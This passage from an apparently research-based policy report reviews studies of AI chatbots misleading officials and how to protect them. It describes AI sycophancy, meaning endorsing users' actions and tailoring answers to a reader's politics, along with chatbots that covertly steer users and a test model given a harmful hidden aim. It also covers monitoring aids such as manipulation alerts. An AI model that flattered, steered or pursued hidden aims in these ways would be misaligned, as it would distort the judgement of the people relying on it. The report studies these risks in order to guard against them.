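Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who got agreeable replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models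 on user ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions, which are closer to an official's work. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but thought the challenging one was very biased. The researchers attributed the change in views to the sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to the validation it gave them. If so, telling a model not to compliment users would make it less pleasant to use but no less misleading.

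Those two studies can't show whether people became less accurate, because their questions had no agreed answers. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a task with a correct answer, which was to find the rule behind sequences of numbers with help from an AI. In the classic version, people see 2, 4, 6 and often guess "even numbers that go up by two". Further examples such as 8, 10, 12 seem to confirm the guess, although the real rule is only that the numbers increase. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often.

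Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly logical person would be misled in this way if she didn't realise that the examples depended on her guess. Suppose an analyst is 70 percent sure that a neighbouring country's exercise is a bluff, which is odds of 7 to 3. A chatbot gives her two points that support this view. If she thinks each point is twice as likely to come up when the exercise is a bluff, she should multiply the odds by 4, to 28 to 3, and become about 90 percent sure. But if the chatbot would have found two supporting points for whatever she believed, they aren't evidence of a bluff, and she should still be 70 percent sure.

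A chatbot could therefore influence confident officials more by agreeing with them than by openly arguing with them. The national-security professionals in the forecasting study gave little weight to advice, and powerful people generally seem to discount it. But an official has no reason to discount advice that matches her own view. A confident official is also more likely than an undecided colleague to reveal her view in her question, which lets a sycophantic model agree with it.

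Unlike argument, sycophancy can't easily lead an official to a conclusion she doesn't already favour, so it is of little use to someone who wants to reverse her position. The danger is that she stops looking for reasons to doubt what she already believes, or acts on it before anyone else can object.

A model may tailor its answer to an official even if she hasn't stated her view. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with the kind of prompt that government guidance recommends, which tells the model who will read the answer. In one case, the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer, but changing the reader from a politician in one main German party to a politician in the other reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Many other substitutions changed nothing, and the tests weren't designed to show how often a reversal happens. Still, a minister who receives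 a briefing tailored this way may think that the evidence happens to favour her party.

### Advice that leans without intent

Models can also favour one kind of action whoever is asking. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested language models on foreign policy questions. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 questions and answers, all designed by international relations scholars. Some widely used models recommended escalation in crises markedly more than others. All of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to Russia or China. In scenarios about cooperation, the models strongly favoured working with other states, especially for the United States and the United Kingdom.

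The researchers attribute these tendencies to the training data, such as how often texts discuss Western-led institutions. They didn't test that explanation, but the lean could have arisen without anyone intending it. An official would also find it hard to notice, because she would normally ask what her own government should do and get one reasonable-sounding answer. She would see the pattern only if she asked the same question on behalf of Russia.

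A difference between countries isn't necessarily an error, though, because escalation may carry different risks for different states and a crisis has no known correct answer. The tests date from early 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, so they are weak evidence of the exact leanings of the models that officials use now. They also measured only what the models recommended, not whether a diplomat would follow a recommendation or even ask for one.

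### Colleagues, rivals and a shared model

Officials have protection that survey participants lack. A draft usually passes through several people before a minister sees it, and some of them may want to find fault with it. Rival agencies can also disagree openly. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge specialists, correctly thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The official estimate included their objections but didn't change its main conclusion, so even a good check can fail when leaders don't act on it.

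Ordinary review does not catch every problem either. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 intelligence products, after a presidential advisory board examined hundreds from the past decade and judged those 19 to be politically biased. Either biased reports had passed the agency's own review, in some cases years earlier, or the board's later review was itself biased. AI was not involved in either case, but a slanted draft from a chatbot would go through the same kind of review.

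Human advisers can supply what a chatbot leaves out, such as the fact that the neighbouring country holds the same exercise every spring. Advisers have always flattered ministers too. They differ in whom and what they flatter, though, and a minister can learn which of them to discount. But a chatbot may give thousands of officials the same kind of agreement at once.

All these checks work better when the people doing them make different mistakes. Suppose two agencies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree 18 percent of the time, and the minister will know to look more closely. When they agree, they will be wrong only about one time in 80. Now suppose both adopt the answer of one model that is right 95 percent of the time. Each agency is more accurate than before, but they never disagree, and their shared answer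 is wrong one time in 20. A minister who still treats their agreement as near-certainty will be relying on answers that are about four times as likely to be wrong.

Reliance on a shared model is already common within departments. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini until it added ChatGPT and Grok about nine months after its launch. At the State Department, one presidential directive changed the model for everyone. *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, so the chatbot's data ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. The new model therefore lacked the result of the 2024 presidential election unless someone supplied it. Diplomats would probably notice that gap quickly,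 but they might not notice a change in how strongly the chatbot's answers supported sanctions.

Using several models should help, but their answers may be less independent than they look. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says that staff can now get a "first, second and third opinion". But Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If three models give an official the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence than agreement among three people with different training.

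Officials can also make the answers more alike by wording their prompts in similar ways. AlgorithmWatch warns that an apparent consensus among officials may only reflect these similar prompts. The risk is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch bases its warning on other research and its own small tests, and it did not observe a government reaching a false consensus.

Some in the intelligence profession argue that a model influences analysts before they reach any conclusion, by framing the problem and suggesting which explanations to consider. They say that analysts drift towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior staff lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgement. The autocomplete experiments offer some support for the claim about framing, since suggestions changed which topics people wrote about. But the argument rests on theories of how people think with tools, not on measurements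 of analysts using a model. To test it, an agency could give two groups of analysts the same reports, let only one group use a model, and count how many different explanations each group considers.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national-security specialists, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. When asked to name the top threats from advanced AI, 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to it. The survey result measures only opinion. Data on how often staff open the sources behind a chatbot's answer in their first month and in their twelfth would be more informative, but no government seems to have published any.

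## What makes people harder to mislead?

Most measures that researchers have tested make people follow misleading AI less often, but few of the experiments checked whether they also make people follow good advice less often. A warning that makes an official resist everything a chatbot tells her will protect her from a slanted briefing, but it will also make her resist a correction she needs.

Suppose a chatbot moves people's views by 10 points, towards the truth when it is right and away from it when it misleads them. A warning that halves both effects does more good than harm only if more than half of the conversations are misleading. If the warning halves the misleading effect but cuts the helpful one by only a quarter, it does more good than harm once more than a third are misleading. The share in an ordinary office is presumably much lower, so a measure that is always on has to reduce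 the misleading effect much more than the helpful one.

| Measure | What it guards against | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a conversation | Argument | Online volunteers |
| Alerts during a conversation | Argument, steering towards a choice | Online volunteers |
| Answering first, waiting, or asking for the advice | Wrong recommendations | Online workers |
| Accountability for accuracy | Wrong recommendations, missed alarms | Students, professional pilots |
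| A second person | Wrong recommendations, missed alarms | Students, some pilots |
| Training about automation errors | Wrong recommendations, missed alarms | Students |
| Alerts instead of recommended moves | Copying without thinking | Chess players, some with master titles |

None of these experiments dealt with writing suggestions, where warnings failed.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

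*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade each person of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to invent evidence.

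Participants changed their minds less if they first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The stronger version of the warning added donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with the milder warning, and by 0.86 with the stronger one, a drop 28 percent smaller than without a warning (interval 16 to 40 percent). Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people gave up the belief altogether, compared with 22.1 percent after the stronger warning.

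If the economists are right, all of that 28 percent was a loss in how much people corrected their mistaken beliefs. No chatbot in the experiment argued for a mistaken belief, so the experiment didn't test whether the warning would also have protected people from adopting one.

The warning didn't make people stop listening, either. Those who saw the strongest version wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as people defending their party's side. They did not find that people who said they knew the topic reacted differently.

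The researchers used only true statements to tell Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. This method could also turn officials against a sound adviser.

### Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

A fourth group in that experiment read only that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and should be treated as "helpful tools". This had no detectable effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, found that a different general warning worked well. This warning was that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may then emphasise one side. In the second of the paper's two experiments, some people also learned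 which side their model would take.

| Topic and model | Warning | Change in persuasion (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, GPT-4.1 | General | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Fifteen political questions, Grok 4.5 | General | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Fifteen political questions, Grok 4.5 | General, plus the model's side | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Across both experiments, with 3,208 people, the warnings reduced persuasion by about half (48.1 percent, interval 36.8 to 59.5). Knowing which side the model was on made no detectable difference. "Half" may overstate the effect, though. The average reduction was 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved about 8.4 points, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact.

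The two general warnings had different effects, perhaps because people guard against a motive more than against an innocent flaw. This is only a guess, since the topics and models also differed.

Orchinik and Rand told every model to change people's minds, so their experiments can't show whether people would resist all models or only misleading ones. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which the researchers see as a sign that the protection is at least partly targeted. But a person can still trust AI in general while dismissing a sound argument from a particular chatbot. The researchers call for tests with accurate AI.

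### Alerts during the conversation

Labels on manipulative passages can show people which sentences to distrust, unlike a warning at the start. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics such as flattery as they appear, explains them, and names the hidden aim they may serve. In an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, those with the labels shifted 78 percent less towards that aim. These participants also found the advice less usable, which was the right response because the model's aim was always harmful. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much good advice people would reject because of a false alarm.

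*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. People without help followed 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations, and people who got simple alerts at the time followed 53.7 percent. Advance briefings and alerts that required a written reply did not significantly help. With about 30 people per group, though, the study could not establish whether the alerts requiring a reply were worse than the simple ones.

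Participants could flag manipulation, but 80 percent never did. They did worst with sycophancy, flagging it 4 percent of the time and following 77 percent of the recommendations that came with it. Officials may overestimate their ability to notice flattery.

People see these alerts for one session, but an official might see them every day for years. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people got used to repeated security warnings.

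### Answering first, or being made to wait

Procedures can also make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 online workers look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Before seeing the advice, others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The researchers call these procedures cognitive forcing.

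| Help from the AI | Found the ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions. With a less reliable AI, forcing would probably have made people more accurate overall.

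The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no evidence that writing down an answer works better than a pause. People tended to catch fewer of the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted more, so an agency that lets its staff choose their own software settings may end up with the least protective ones. The procedures helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others.

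People who answer before seeing advice risk clinging to a bad answer. In *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, tournament chess players judged positions from past games and could revise their judgements after seeing another player's. The weaker players lost more by sticking with their first judgement when the advice was good. The advisers were human, but an official outside her own field is much like a weak player with a strong adviser. A rough first answer, with a note of how unsure she is, might be safer for her than a firm one, though these experiments didn't test that.

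Forcing may not work in every profession either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which three forcing procedures did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Accountability for being right

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students on a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task with 52 students. They made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but only when they were not held accountable.

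The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Professionals may also feel responsible enough already, in which case requiring officials to sign another form would add little.

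What people are accountable for probably matters too, since having to justify their evaluations made politicians rely more on their attitudes. People who are accountable for accuracy also have to spend time checking, and an agency can hold them to that standard only if it eventually learns which decisions were right.

### A second person, and a second model

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether working in pairs helps people catch an automated aid's mistakes. The 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, knowing that their gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Skitka notes that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs,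 but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

The second student shared the monitoring and also had arithmetic to do. The experiment suggests that making two people responsible for a decision isn't enough to make them harder to mislead. But nobody asked either student to argue against the aid, so a colleague whose job is to disagree might still help.

A second model could argue the opposite case. The alert systems above only label tactics. The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where a second conversation more than undid the effect of a misleading one, but by then participants had been told that the first chatbot might have lied. An opposing model would also argue against good advice and give an official twice as much to read. If the two models were equally persuasive, they might leave her roughly where she started, whichever was right.

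### Training

Skitka also compared three ways of briefing students about the aid. Students told only that they could verify its instructions averaged 3.84 commission errors out of a possible 6, and those told they must verify them averaged 3.31. Students taught about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them averaged 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. The training did not reduce omission errors. This may be because trained students can check a wrong instruction, but have no instruction to check when the aid misses an event.

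Skitka tested this in an experiment but reports random assignment only for the roles of pilot and co-pilot. Orchinik and Rand did assign their warning at random, but it was a paragraph of text, which may not count as training. The West Point cadets' training was not randomly assigned, and the randomised training of Pakistani judges included no test with wrong answers. So there is some good evidence for brief instruction, but very little for the longer courses that governments are more likely to buy.

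### Pointing to the problem without giving the answer

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical. In the rest, players got no help.

Recommended moves improved the immediate decision most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. One player says in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating". Alerts helped less at the critical moment but also improved later play. Alerts alone gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of recommended moves, but gave weaker players less.

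The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment did not test whether alerts protect people from a misleading system. They plausibly would, because an alert contains no conclusion to copy, but a bad system could still omit an alert when one is needed. Alerts also take time to act on, so they would suit a desk officer reviewing a week of reports better than someone with seconds to respond to a missile.

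### Explanations

People can be misled even when an AI explains its advice. In the meal experiment, people who were immediately shown the AI's explanation found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Every version of the AI gave explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped or hurt. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which makes them more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

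Explanations can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice when the answer is easy enough to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. It is unclear whether the extra detail in the Israeli targeting experiment met that condition.

The most useful explanation for an official may therefore be the shortest. If a chatbot's answer is that a treaty bans a certain furnace, and it cites the clause, she can read the clause in a minute. Three paragraphs on why a rival government probably built a factory would take far longer to check, and she might need to know enough about that government to answer the question herself.
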